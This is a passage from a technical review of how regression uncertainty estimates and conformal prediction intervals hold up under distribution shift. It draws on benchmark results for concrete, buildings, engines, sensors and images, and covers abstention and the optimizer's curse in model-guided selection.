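This is 82% for a case one standard deviation below the average, 50% at the average and 18% one standard deviation above. The test cases therefore cluster at high values, but the training data still include some cases like them.

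Under hard shift, the training data stop at a threshold and the test cases lie beyond it. The models have to extrapolate in the first five rows of the next table. In the last two, the inputs overlap but their relation to the target changes. The third column shows how many times larger the median error across methods was than on the random split. The last column roughly estimates the coverage that correct 95% intervals would have if Gaussian errors grew by this factor and the intervals kept their width.

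| Target | Hard shift | Growth of error | Coverage if widths stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of concrete | Up to 28 days old → older | 3.6 | 41% |
| Heating load of a building | Glazing up to 25% → 40% | 5.6 | 27% |
| Output of a power plant | Coolest 75% of hours → hottest 25% | 1.4 | 84% |
| Resistance of a yacht hull | Lower → higher relative speeds | 70 | 2% |
| Wear of a ship's turbine compressor | Up to 21 knots → 24–27 knots | 14 | 11% |
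| Remaining life of a jet engine | One type of fault → a second type as well | 1.4 | 84% |
| Carbon monoxide from a cheap sensor | Before December → from December | 2 | 67% |

Lawal and colleagues tuned every method on the training conditions only, as an engineer must before deployment. The next table gives results averaged over the seven datasets for the 11 methods that always return an interval. "Worst group" is the coverage in the worst subgroup of test cases, such as one band of concrete ages. Width is a share of the target's full range.

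| Method | Random split | Mild shift | Mild shift, worst group | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% | 0.56 |
| Gaussian process, rescaled on held-out errors | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 0.67 |
| Mean-field Bayesian network | 96% | 90% | 81% | 54% | 0.29 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% | 0.31 |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 0.41 |
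| Quantile network | 90% | 85% | 77% | 46% | 0.27 |
| Trees, mean and variance | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% | 0.15 |
| Trees, quantile forest | 93% | 92% | 87% | 55% | 0.26 |
| Trees, boosted quantiles | 81% | 81% | 72% | 48% | 0.25 |
| Trees, constant width from held-out errors | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 0.22 |
| Trees, boosted quantiles adjusted on held-out errors | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% | 0.31 |

The twelfth method can withhold a prediction. Its coverage was close to the target on most of the cases where it made one, but under hard shift it withheld 85% of predictions on average.

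On a random split, six of the 11 methods looked almost equally good, with coverage of 96%. Mild shift lowered their coverage by only 2 to 7 points on average, but the losses were uneven across groups. For all methods except the rescaled Gaussian process, coverage in the worst group was 5 to 10 points below the average. The deep ensemble covered 91% of cases overall and 81% in its worst group. For concrete, yachts and ships, the groups are bands of the shift variable, so their coverage shows how reliability declines with distance from the training data. An engineer who saw only the 91% average would underestimate the risk for the oldest concrete.

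Under hard shift, average coverage was between 40% and 75%, but results varied widely by dataset. On the five extrapolation datasets, the 11 methods averaged 46%, with individual results from 0% to 100%. On the other two datasets, they averaged 81%.

The methods' ranking also changed from dataset to dataset. No method had the best interval score on more than two of the seven datasets, and a statistical test found no systematic difference in their ranks (p = 0.63). With so few datasets, the test could have missed a real difference, but these results cannot justify choosing one method over the others for a new extrapolation problem.

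### Errors grow faster than intervals

Coverage tended to fall more where prediction error grew more, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across the 77 combinations of method and dataset. Gustafsson and colleagues found the same pattern on their images, with the cell nuclei images as the clearest exception.

The intervals adapted little to the shift. If they had all kept their width, coverage under hard shift would have averaged about 45% over the seven datasets, according to the rough calculation in the first table. The 11 methods actually averaged 56%, so widening the intervals gained about ten points, where a full correction would have gained 50. The calculation ignores that many errors lie mostly in one direction and that some methods started below 95% coverage.

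An accurate method does not necessarily have good coverage. Under hard shift, the three methods with the smallest errors all use trees, and they covered only 40% to 55% of the true values. The deep ensemble covered 60%, although its errors were the second largest of the 11 methods. In classification, by contrast, Ovadia and colleagues found that their ensembles were the most accurate under shift. One likely reason is that ReLU networks extrapolate in straight lines beyond the data. A regression model's error therefore keeps growing with distance from the data, while a classifier can at worst choose a wrong class.

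### Tree models repeat their last value

A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, such as whether a building's glazing exceeds 17% of its floor area, and returns a value stored for the training cases with the same answers. Tree-based models combine hundreds of these trees and are popular for tables of engineering data because they are accurate and easy to train.

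A decision tree's questions can only separate cases that occur in training. In the heating dataset, the training buildings have at most 25% glazing and the test buildings have 40%. No question separates these levels, so every tree treats a building with 40% glazing exactly like one with 25%. In one training run reported by Lawal and colleagues, two tree-based models predicted an average heating load of 22.8 kWh/m² for buildings with 40% glazing, the same as for those with 25%. The observed average at 40% was 25.4 kWh/m².

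The intervals stay the same too, because the quantiles or variances come from the same groups of training cases. For all five tree-based methods, the intervals covered between 2% and 4% of the test buildings. The prediction was only about a tenth too low, but most of the intervals were too narrow to include that error. Adjusting the intervals on held-out data did not help, because the held-out buildings also had at most 25% glazing, where the predictions were good. On the yacht data, where resistance rises steeply with speed, every tree-based method had zero coverage.

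In the same run, the deep ensemble continued the upward trend and predicted 24.5. It had the best interval score on this dataset. The trend happened to continue in a nearly straight line, which is how ReLU networks extrapolate, but no one could have confirmed from the training data that it would.

### Gaussian processes widen as the kernel dictates

The two Gaussian process methods had the highest average coverage under hard shift because a Gaussian process's variance grows away from the training data. They also had the widest intervals, which on average spanned more than half of the target's range. The mean also returns to its prior value away from the training data, which can make the prediction worse. For the heating data, the Gaussian process's prediction at 40% glazing moved away from the observed 25.4, to 21.9, while its interval widened.

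The kernel sets how fast the variance grows, so Lawal and colleagues compared the usual Gaussian-shaped kernel with the one that scored best on held-out cases from the training conditions. The best-scoring kernel was usually a Matérn kernel, which assumes a rougher function. The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals under hard shift.

| Dataset | Usual kernel | Tuned kernel | Usual kernel, rescaled | Tuned kernel, rescaled |
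|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's compressor | 100% | 80% | 100% | 54% |
| Heating load | 8% | 48% | 25% | 72% |

Tuning reduced coverage for the ship and raised it for the buildings. The intervals that reached 100% coverage for the ship were about twice as wide as the range of all the values in the dataset, so they were less informative to an engineer than a list of past measurements. On the yacht data, the rescaled Gaussian process had only 32% coverage but still had the best interval score of any method.

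The swings in this table are extreme cases of a more general result. For the eight methods that Lawal and colleagues tuned, improvement on held-out data from the training conditions was a weak guide to improvement on the test data, and almost no guide under hard shift. The rank correlation between the two was 0.33 on the random split, 0.40 under mild shift and 0.04 under hard shift. Tuned models beat the default settings in 59% of cases on the random split, 58% under mild shift and 49% under hard shift. The held-out data contain no cases beyond the threshold, so they can't be used to tell which kernel or network size extrapolates best. Coverage under hard shift was about the same with the default settings, at 37% to 73%, so tuning did not cause the failures.

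### Ensembles rank errors but understate them

The deep ensemble's intervals were often wider where its errors were larger. Under hard shift, the median rank correlation between width and error was 0.65, compared with about 0.2 for the tree-based quantile methods. But the ensemble's 95% intervals covered only 60% of the true values. If its errors were Gaussian, the stated standard deviations would have to be 2.3 times as large to reach 95% coverage.

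The earlier identity for ensembles explains how both can be true. The members' disagreement measures only the part of the error that they don't share. Far from the data, the members extrapolate in slightly different directions, so their disagreement grows with distance. If they all miss a bend in the true function, their shared error also grows with distance, usually faster than their disagreement, so the widths increase in the right places but by too little.

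Since the ranking is good, multiplying all the widths by a constant might correct them. Lawal and colleagues suggest that a constant fitted on data from the new conditions could restore much of the coverage. They leave open whether one fitted on the original data would, but their figures make this unlikely. The ensemble already covered 96% of cases on the random split, so a constant fitted there would be close to 1 and would change almost nothing.

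The car-body simulations from the previous section don't necessarily contradict this, even though a constant fitted on familiar cars kept coverage near 95% on new body styles. The shift was mild, and that ensemble had no variance output and needed a constant of about 3, which also tripled any growth in the disagreement.

How the intervals are adjusted matters for the same reason. Suppose an ensemble's intervals extend 1 m to each side on familiar images but need to extend 5 m, and that they triple to 3 m on shifted images because the ensemble's members disagree more. Adding a constant 4 m, as Gustafsson and colleagues did, gives 7 m on the shifted images, while multiplying by 5 gives 15 m. Their benchmark therefore limits how much an ensemble with a small spread can respond to a shift, and may understate how well ensembles can perform.

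### Shifts that the inputs do not reveal

In all the methods described so far, the interval depends only on the training data and the input. After a conditional shift, in which the relation between input and target changes, the model therefore returns the same interval for the same input, however different the true value now is. Haußmann and colleagues class the resulting uncertainty as epistemic uncertainty about where a model is valid. A natural measure of it is the distance between the old and new relations, but they note that this distance is typically unobservable.

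The carbon monoxide data are a real example. From March 2004 to April 2005, a cheap device with five sensor channels stood next to a certified analyser on an Italian road. The models learn to predict the analyser's carbon monoxide reading from the device's signals, temperature and humidity. Lawal and colleagues trained them on the hours before 1 December and tested them on the hours after it. In winter, the weather and the ageing of the sensors changed the relation between signal and concentration. Few individual readings looked unusual, since for any single input at most 1.6% of the winter hours fell outside the earlier range.

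Four of the methods were followed month by month in one run. On held-out hours from before December, the 95% intervals covered 93% to 97% of the true values. From December to March, the Gaussian process covered 69% to 74% each month, the deep ensemble 77% to 84%, and the adjusted tree quantiles 86% to 93%. Coverage dropped when the season changed and stayed low, and a test in November would have given no warning of this.

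The Gaussian processes, which had the highest coverage in extrapolation, were the worst methods here. Their variance depends on the distance between inputs, and the winter inputs were close to earlier ones, so the intervals stayed narrow. Tree-based models did better here than in extrapolation because the training data still contained similar cases.

This is not a pure conditional shift, because the inputs changed too. Single readings stayed within their earlier range, but their combinations changed enough that the method that can abstain declined to predict for about two thirds of the winter hours. Mounting a camera at a different height is also not a pure case, since it changes the images somewhat. In a pure case, such as a sensor whose signal drifts while the inputs look the same as before, only new measurements of the true value can reveal the problem.

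Data from a new source can differ from the training data in several ways at once. *SteelAgent* (2026) predicts the tensile strength of steel with boosted trees and 90% intervals adjusted on held-out data. When the test cases came from a source absent from training, coverage was 37.6% instead of 90%. The paper notes that coverage alone can't identify the type of shift.

Such a loss of coverage affects any calculation based on the intervals. *SteelAgent* also converts an interval into a probability that the steel meets a minimum strength, assuming Gaussian errors. Suppose the predicted strength is 50 MPa above the minimum and the 90% interval extends 50 MPa to each side. The stated probability of meeting the minimum is then 95%. If intervals of this width contain the true strength only 38% of the time, and the errors are still Gaussian and centred on zero, the probability is about 69%.

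### Do larger models do better?

Both benchmarks used small models. Gustafsson and colleagues shrank their images to 64 × 64 pixels (the skin lesion images were originally 450 × 600) and did not tune the networks for each dataset. Lawal and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on at most 3,000 rows, and only one of their datasets came from a long field deployment. Larger models might make smaller errors under shift, which would leave less error for their uncertainty estimates to account for.

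Tangsali and colleagues used larger networks to predict the air flow around a wing section, and in one test the networks had to extrapolate. The wing's angle to the air ranged from about −2.5° to 12.5° in training, while the test included angles down to −4.9° and up to 14.9°. Multiplying the predicted standard deviations by constants fitted on familiar angles made them match the errors there. At the new angles, the root mean square ratio of error to predicted standard deviation rose from 1 to 2.0 for Monte Carlo dropout and to 4.7 for a network with a Gaussian process as its last layer.

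The dropout result looks better than it is because that network already had more than twice the other network's error at familiar angles, which left less room for its error to grow. The Gaussian process has a different weakness. It measures distance between features that the network computes, not between the inputs themselves, so its variance may not grow if the network gives an unfamiliar case features like those of familiar ones.

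On tabular data, pretrained models now compete with models trained for each task. TabPFN, for example, is pretrained on millions of synthetic tables. Given a new table of training cases, it returns predictive distributions for new cases without further training. In *TabReliBench*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested seven such models on 81 regression datasets. The models' 90% intervals generally covered close to 90% of the true values without any adjustment, and were narrower than those of older methods. But Zhao and colleagues split each dataset at random, and most methods in the other benchmarks also did well under that condition.

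Such a model's behavior beyond its data depends on the synthetic tables used to pretrain it, much as a Gaussian process's behavior depends on its kernel. Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*, compared TabPFN with Gaussian processes on standard test functions. On one smooth function with ten inputs and 100 training points, the Gaussian process had an interval score of 0.11 and TabPFN 2.46 (lower is better). On a different function with 400 points, the Gaussian process scored 1.59 and TabPFN 0.50. So even without a shift, which prior fits better depends on the function. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) similarly states that calibration can be expected only for tasks that resemble the synthetic tables. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tests pretrained tabular models under shift on 14 datasets,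 but only for classification.

Evidence on large vision models is also limited. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models* combined five uncertainty methods with Depth Anything V2, a pretrained model that estimates distance from single images. In an indoor example, Monte Carlo dropout gave high uncertainty where the errors were large. This result concerns only how the uncertainty ranks errors. The deep ensemble also ranked errors well under hard shift, but its intervals contained only 60% of the true values.

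*Modular Foundation Models for Time-Series Perception in Digital Twins* (2026) reports coverage for a pretrained regression model that estimates a temperature inside a generating unit from other measurements. On the unit that supplied its training data, the model's 95% intervals covered about 93.5% of the true temperatures. On a different unit, its stated variance rose, but coverage fell to 65%. The model tended to overestimate the temperature there, particularly at the lowest values. The paper attributes the drop in coverage to differences between the two datasets, since even units of identical design can behave differently and their measuring systems can differ in sensitivity.

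## Can conformal prediction or abstention restore reliability under shift?

Conformal prediction sets the width of prediction intervals from a model's errors on held-out calibration cases. It guarantees coverage for any model, however poor, if the calibration and test cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Distribution shift breaks this condition. Several extensions compensate for particular kinds of shift, but the best known often does so by returning no usable interval.

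### A guarantee from ranking errors

The simplest version is split conformal prediction. Suppose an engineer wants 90% intervals from a trained distance model and has 19 further images with known distances.

1. Run the model on the 19 images and record the absolute errors.
2. Sort the errors and take the 18th smallest, say 4 m.
3. For every new image, state the predicted distance ± 4 m.

The new image's error brings the total to 20. If the images are exchangeable and no two errors are equal, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. The interval misses only if the new error is the largest or second largest, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%. This argument doesn't depend on the model or the shape of the error distribution, but a bad model gets wide intervals.

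For $n$ calibration errors and a target coverage of $1-\alpha$, the interval's half-width is the error with rank $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) proves the coverage guarantee and shows that, without ties, coverage exceeds the target by at most $1/(n+1)$. If the required rank is larger than $n$, the interval is infinite. A finite 90% interval therefore needs at least 9 calibration errors, a 95% interval 19, and a 99.9% interval 999.

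The 90% guarantee is an average over calibration sets as well as new images, so coverage can fall short if the calibration images happen to be easy. With independent cases, about 1 in 12 calibration sets of 19 images gives long-run coverage below 80%. With 1,000 calibration errors, coverage usually stays within two percentage points of 90%. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a stricter threshold, which keeps coverage at or above the target for all but a chosen small share of calibration sets.

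### Adaptive intervals and sets of classes

Split conformal intervals are as wide in sunshine as in fog. Romano, Patterson and Candès addressed this in *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019). A quantile network first predicts a lower end $l(x)$ and an upper end $u(x)$. Each calibration case then gets the score

$$\max\{l(x)-y,\; y-u(x)\},$$

which is the distance by which the true value lies outside the predicted range, or a negative number if it lies inside. The ranking rule picks one of these scores, and the procedure moves both ends outwards by that amount. If the network predicts 36.7 m to 43.3 m and the chosen score is 1.5 m, the interval becomes 35.2 m to 44.8 m. A negative score narrows the interval. The guarantee still concerns the average over all inputs, but *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that coverage at individual inputs improves as the network's quantiles become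 more accurate.

For a classifier, the same ranking produces a set of labels. The score can be one minus the classifier's probability for the correct class. If the chosen score is 0.90, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 10%. With the earlier probabilities of 84.4% for "pedestrian", 11.4% for "cyclist" and 4.2% for "car", the set is "pedestrian or cyclist". The largest possible set is the full list of classes, which is certain to include the correct one if the obstacle belongs to any of them, whereas no finite interval is certain to contain the true distance.

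Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, calibrate classifiers on unlabelled images from the new conditions, using the classifier's own predictions as labels. This recovered some of the lost coverage on three image datasets, but made the prediction sets larger. The method has no direct counterpart in regression, because a prediction compared with itself always has an error of zero.

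Some of the intervals that failed in the previous section were conformal. Gustafsson and colleagues adjusted all their intervals with the score above, and the three methods from Lawal and colleagues that set interval widths from held-out errors are also conformal.

### Calibrating on rows instead of engines

The guarantee can fail even when the conditions of use don't change. Lawal and colleagues showed this with simulated turbofan engines. Each engine has one row of sensor readings per operating cycle, and the models predict how many cycles remain before the engine fails. They calibrated each method twice, once on whole engines kept out of training and once on rows drawn at random from all the training engines. They tested both versions on new engines with the same type of fault. The worst group in the table is the band of remaining life with the lowest coverage.

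| Method | Coverage, engines | Coverage, rows | Worst group, engines | Worst group, rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant width | 96% | 90% | 90% | 78% |
| Adjusted tree quantiles | 95% | 93% | 85% | 81% |
| Rescaled Gaussian process | 96% | 91% | 91% | 80% |

Calibrating on rows lowered coverage by 2 to 6 points, and by up to 12 points in the worst group. The model had already seen other cycles of the same engines, so its errors on the calibration rows were smaller than on a new engine. The calibration rows were exchangeable with further rows from those engines, but predictions are not needed for those rows. The faulty intervals were also 10–30% narrower, so they would look better in a comparison that did not test new engines. Video frames from one drive have the same problem, so a developer of a distance model should set aside whole drives.

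### Reweighting the calibration errors

Under covariate shift, where only the inputs change, the calibration errors are still relevant, but in the wrong proportions. Tibshirani and colleagues correct the proportions with weights. Let $w(x)$ be the ratio of how common an input $x$ is in the new conditions to how common it was in the old ones. For a new input $x$, calibration error $i$ gets the weight

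$$p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j) + w(x)},$$

and the remaining weight, $w(x)$ divided by the same sum, belongs to the new case. Its error is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. The half-width is the smallest error at which the accumulated weight reaches 90%. If the ratio is known exactly, the coverage is at least 90% in the new conditions.

If 20% of the old images show fog and 60% of the new ones do, a foggy image has a ratio of 3 and a clear one a ratio of 0.5. Suppose there are 160 clear and 40 foggy calibration images, and every error in fog is larger than every error in clear weather. Without weights, the half-width is the 181st smallest error, which is the 21st smallest foggy error. This covers about half of the foggy images and 71% of all new images. With weights, the half-width for a foggy image is the 35th smallest foggy error, and coverage in the new conditions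 rises to about 91%.

If the engineer has only 16 clear and 4 foggy calibration images, a new foggy image has a weight of 3/(8 + 12 + 3), or 13%. The calibration errors have a combined weight of only 87%, which is less than the required 90%, so the interval is unlimited and, in practice, the method abstains.

Weighting also makes the sample less informative. A common formula for the effective sample size is

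$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}.$$

For the 200 images above, it gives 100.

The ratio is rarely known, but an engineer can estimate it without any true distances by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability $p$ of being new, the ratio is proportional to $p/(1-p)$. Tibshirani and colleagues tried this on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, over 5,000 random splits. Ordinary 90% intervals covered 90.2% of the values without shift and 82.2% after the researchers resampled the test cases to create a shift. Exact weights raised the coverage to 90.8%, and weights from two kinds of classifier raised it to 91.0%. The data had only five input variables, and the resampling guaranteed that every shifted case came from the original range.

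The same method can handle label shift, where the distribution of target values changes but the distribution of inputs for each value stays the same. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) covers label shift alongside covariate shift.

### How often the weighted method answers

The twelfth method in Lawal and colleagues' benchmark applies these weights to conformalised quantile regression, using estimated ratios and a coverage target of 95%. The table shows how often the method abstained and what share of true values its remaining intervals contained.

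| Target | Effective sample, mild shift | Abstained, mild shift | Coverage, mild shift | Abstained, hard shift | Coverage, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of concrete | 38 | 26% | 95% | 97% | 67% |
| Heating load | 12 | 54% | 94% | 100% | none answered |
| Output of a power plant | 172 | 0% | 97% | 95% | 93% |
| Resistance of a yacht hull | 7 | 76% | 90% | 100% | none answered |
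| Wear of a ship's compressor | 130 | 0% | 94% | 100% | none answered |
| Remaining life of a jet engine | 203 | 1% | 96% | 37% | 97% |
| Carbon monoxide | 125 | 0% | 97% | 68% | 95% |

Weighting worked under mild shift. On the six datasets where the researchers controlled the shift through a single variable, it raised average coverage from 91% to 95% and coverage in the worst group from 83% to 92%. The method abstained often only where the effective sample was small, because under the ranking rule a 95% interval needs at least 19 equally weighted errors. Poor estimates of the ratio did not cause the abstentions, since on the same six datasets the method abstained in 28% of cases with exact ratios and 26% with estimated ones.

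Under hard shift, the method's average abstention rate was 85% overall and 98% on the five datasets that required extrapolation. Abstaining is the right response on those five, because the calibration data contain no cases from beyond the threshold.

It answered only about eight concrete cases per run, and just 67% of those intervals contained the true strength. With an exact ratio it would have abstained on all of them, because the original data had no concrete older than 28 days. It probably answered them because the estimated ratio changes smoothly with age and so stays moderate just past 28 days.

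For the jet engines and the carbon monoxide sensor, coverage was close to the target on the cases the method answered, but this was not guaranteed. The weights depend only on the inputs. If a camera's housing warps so that every obstacle is 5 m nearer than it appears, but the images look the same as before, all weights equal 1 and the method returns its usual intervals.

Newer work also aims at coverage for individual inputs. *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (2026) reports that its method makes this coverage more robust on nine regression datasets, including some on traffic forecasting and epidemics.

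### Trusting recent cases more

In many systems the calibration cases arrive in order of time, and recent ones resemble the next case most. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give each case a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 that the engineer fixes in advance, for example $0.99^k$ for a case $k$ steps ago. They proved a limit on how much coverage a shift can cost. For independent cases it is

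$$\text{loss of coverage} \le \frac{2\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, d_i}{1+\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i},$$

where $d_i$ is the total variation distance between the distributions of case $i$ and the new case, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. The bound holds for every kind of shift, including a changed relation between input and target. If nothing has shifted, all $d_i$ are zero and the full guarantee returns.

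The bound is only as useful as the engineer's knowledge of the distances. If the data changed suddenly $k$ steps ago, weights of $0.99^k$ limit the loss of coverage to $0.99^k$, which is 37 percentage points after 100 new cases and less than one point after 500. A loss of one point is small for a 90% interval, but it would make misses 11 times as frequent for a 99.9% interval. Weights that decay faster shorten the wait but reduce the effective sample size. Even with weights of $0.99^k$, the new case always holds more than 1% of the total weight, so any interval with a target of 99% or higher is infinitely wide. Setting the weights of all past cases to zero would reduce the possible loss to zero but make every interval infinitely wide.

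Barber and colleagues tested the weights on electricity transfers between two Australian states, with 3,444 time points over two and a half years. Ordinary conformal intervals with a 90% target covered 85.2%, mainly because transfers became more erratic in the middle of the period. The weights raised coverage to 89.0%. Also refitting the prediction model with more weight on recent data gave 89.3%, with intervals narrower than the ordinary ones. When the researchers shuffled the time points to remove the drift, ordinary intervals covered 89.9%.

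### Adjusting after every outcome

If the true value arrives soon after each prediction, the intervals can respond to their own misses. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed miss rate $\alpha$ in the ranking rule by a value $\alpha_t$, which they update after every outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{miss}_t).$$

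Here $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a step size. With a target miss rate of 10% and their step size of 0.005, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045, which widens the next interval. A hit raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.0005. These changes balance when one interval in ten misses.

The average miss rate approaches 10% for any sequence of data, even one designed to defeat the method. This is because after enough misses $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, and the interval becomes infinite and can't miss. Starting from 0.1, that takes at most 23 misses in a row. Convergence can be slow, since after $T$ predictions the miss rate may still differ from 10% by up to $181/T$, which is 18 percentage points after 1,000 predictions. A step size ten times as large reduces the 23 misses to 3, but makes the intervals fluctuate between too wide and too narrow.

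Gibbs and Candès applied the adaptive method to daily forecasts of how strongly share prices would fluctuate. During the 2008 financial crisis, coverage for the mortgage company Fannie Mae fell when $\alpha$ was fixed but stayed near 90% with the adaptive method. They plotted four of the 12 shares they examined, chosen because the fixed method failed on them, and reported that the adaptive method did well on all 12.

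A correct average over time can hide clusters of misses. Critics have also objected that the method only compensates for past misses by making later intervals too wide. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) addresses this objection with a version that tunes its own step size. If this version only compensated for past misses, coverage should be too high when $\alpha_t$ is small and too low when it is large. On real data, coverage was close to 90% at nearly all values of $\alpha_t$. This result is reassuring for those data, but the test's error bars have no guarantee under shift.

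To shorten the delay in adapting, *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) revises earlier predictions as new data arrive, so that the old errors reflect the current model. In two simulations with a sudden shift, its 90% intervals covered 90.5% and 90.3% of the true values. Four methods without this revision covered 91% to 96%, with intervals at least 19% wider. *When World Models Lie* (2026) uses the original update rule in safety analysis for systems that plan with a learned model of their surroundings.

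When a system acts on its prediction intervals, the intervals can themselves cause a shift. A car that brakes earlier because its intervals have widened will then record different images. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that updating safety margins can invalidate the conformal guarantee for this reason. It accounts for the effect by comparing the errors that the same random events would produce under the old and new margins.

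All these updates need true values. A car can often check a distance estimate seconds later, when the obstacle is closer, but an engine's true remaining life is known only once it fails. The carbon monoxide sensor has no true values after the certified analyser is removed, and keeping the analyser in place would make the low-cost sensor largely unnecessary. Lawal and colleagues describe how many true values are needed after a shift as an open question.

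### Refusing unfamiliar inputs

Selective prediction makes abstention a separate step. The system computes an uncertainty score for each input and answers only if the score is below a threshold. Gustafsson and colleagues combined this method with their mean-variance network and compared three scores.

One score is the network's predicted variance. The other two use features, the 512 numbers that the network computes from an image before its final layers. For the density score, the researchers fitted a mixture of four Gaussians to the features of the training images, and the system rejects an image whose features have low density under this mixture. The neighbour score is the average distance from an image's features to those of the ten nearest training images. The researchers set each score's threshold so that the system would answer 95% of the validation images. The table shows results for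 the density score, with a target coverage of 90%.

| Test images | Coverage, all images | Coverage, answered images | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells, counts beyond the training range | 54% | 89% | 54% |
| Chairs, angles beyond the training range | 62% | 90% | 66% |
| Wealth, other African countries | 84% | 85% | 94% |
| Heart chamber, filled | 73% | 75% | 71% |
| Brain scans, other patients | 87% | 88% | 97% |
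| Skin lesions, Australia | 80% | 82% | 85% |
| Cell nuclei, another institution | 59% | 60% | 91% |
| Buildings, rural Austria | 70% | 77% | 65% |

On the synthetic cells and chairs, the density score worked almost perfectly. About half of the cell counts lay within the training range, and the system made predictions for 54% of the images. The neighbour score did slightly worse, with 86% coverage on the cells, and the predicted variance did much worse, with 69%.

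Refusing to answer helped little on real images. The figures imply that intervals for the rejected synthetic cell images would have covered only about 14% of the true counts, so rejecting them was right. For the rejected heart images, coverage would have been about 68%, only slightly below the 75% for the images that the system answered. The score identified images that looked different, but these were mostly not the ones with large errors. For buildings, rejecting images by the neighbour score lowered coverage from 70% to 65%. Gustafsson and colleagues could not explain why refusing worked better on synthetic images, and suggest that real images may need better models of what is familiar.

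Like the weights above, none of these scores can detect a shift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

### When refusing is safe

An unlimited interval always contains the true value, but the system still has to act. A car that brakes whenever its interval includes distances below 35 m would brake every time the interval was unlimited. Braking hard on a clear road is also dangerous when there is traffic behind. Lawal and colleagues write that abstention "transfers the decision rather than resolving the uncertainty", and list possible recipients, such as a human reviewer, a conservative default value or a new measurement.

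Whether abstention is safe depends on how well the fallback works in the conditions that trigger it and how quickly it is available. A radiologist can measure a heart chamber by hand the same afternoon, but a driver who needs five seconds to take over at 130 km/h travels 181 m in that time, in the same fog that degraded the camera's image. Gustafsson and colleagues expect that many medical applications would tolerate a system that answers very few cases if its intervals for those cases were well calibrated. In their tests on real images, the system often abstained on many cases and was still overconfident on the rest, so reviewers would have extra work and no assurance about the cases they never see.

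Refusals also come in clusters. In the heart example, a hospital that used the validation data to plan for its reviewers to check 5% of images would need them to check 29%. Coverage on answered cases doesn't measure this workload, so a test report also needs to include the refusal rate in the new conditions.

Measuring true values under the new conditions is often better than abstaining repeatedly. By the ranking argument, 19 independent cases measured this way are enough for a valid 95% interval, whatever the shift was, as long as the conditions then stay the same. The interval's half-width is the largest absolute error among the 19 cases. For concrete, the engineer would have to wait until 19 specimens had reached the age in question.

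## What happens when inputs are chosen because the model rates them highly?

Some systems cause a shift themselves by searching for inputs with high predicted values, whereas the shifts in the previous sections came from outside the system, such as from a new season, another hospital or a different camera. For example, an engineer may use a model to score thousands of concrete mixes and then cast the one with the highest predicted strength. In model-based reinforcement learning, a program learns a simulator from recorded data and looks for actions that do well in it. Developers also train language models to write answers that a second model, the reward model, scores highly. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) calls this kind of shift feedback covariate shift, because the new inputs depend on the model and therefore on its training data.

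Choosing inputs because the model rates them highly favours inputs whose value the model overestimates. An uncertainty estimate that is right on average can therefore be badly wrong for the selected input.

### The selection effect

Suppose that 100 concrete mixes all have a true strength of 50 MPa. The model's errors are independent and Gaussian, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4 MPa, and its uncertainty estimates match this distribution. Each 95% interval extends 7.8 MPa to either side of the prediction and has a 95% chance of containing the true strength.

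The engineer picks the mix with the highest prediction, which is also the one with the largest error because the true strengths are equal. As *Decision System Engineering* (2026) explains, the average overestimate is the standard deviation times the expected maximum of $N$ standard Gaussian numbers. For 100 candidates the expected maximum is 2.51, so the chosen mix's prediction averages 60 MPa, with an interval from 52 to 68 MPa.

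The interval misses if the winner's error exceeds 1.96 standard deviations. Each mix has a 97.5% chance of staying below that, so the probability of a miss is

$$1 - 0.975^{100} \approx 0.92.$$

| Candidates | Average overestimate of the winner | Winner's 95% interval misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% |
| 10 | 1.54 standard deviations | 22% |
| 100 | 2.51 standard deviations | 92% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 standard deviations | nearly always |

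The model is working correctly here, since about 95 of its 100 intervals contain the true strength. This kind of bias is called the "optimizer's curse", a name that *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) traces to a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler.

The effect is weaker when the candidates' true strengths differ. If the true strengths also vary around 50 MPa with a standard deviation of 4 MPa, the winner's average prediction is 64 MPa and its average true strength is 57 MPa. Its interval misses the true strength about 40% of the time. An engineer who knows how much the true strengths vary can correct for this by halving each prediction's distance from 50 MPa. This correction is Bayesian inference with the right prior, and the resulting distribution is valid however the engineer picks the mix. But for mixes unlike any tested before, nobody knows the right prior.

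### Searching where the model is wrong

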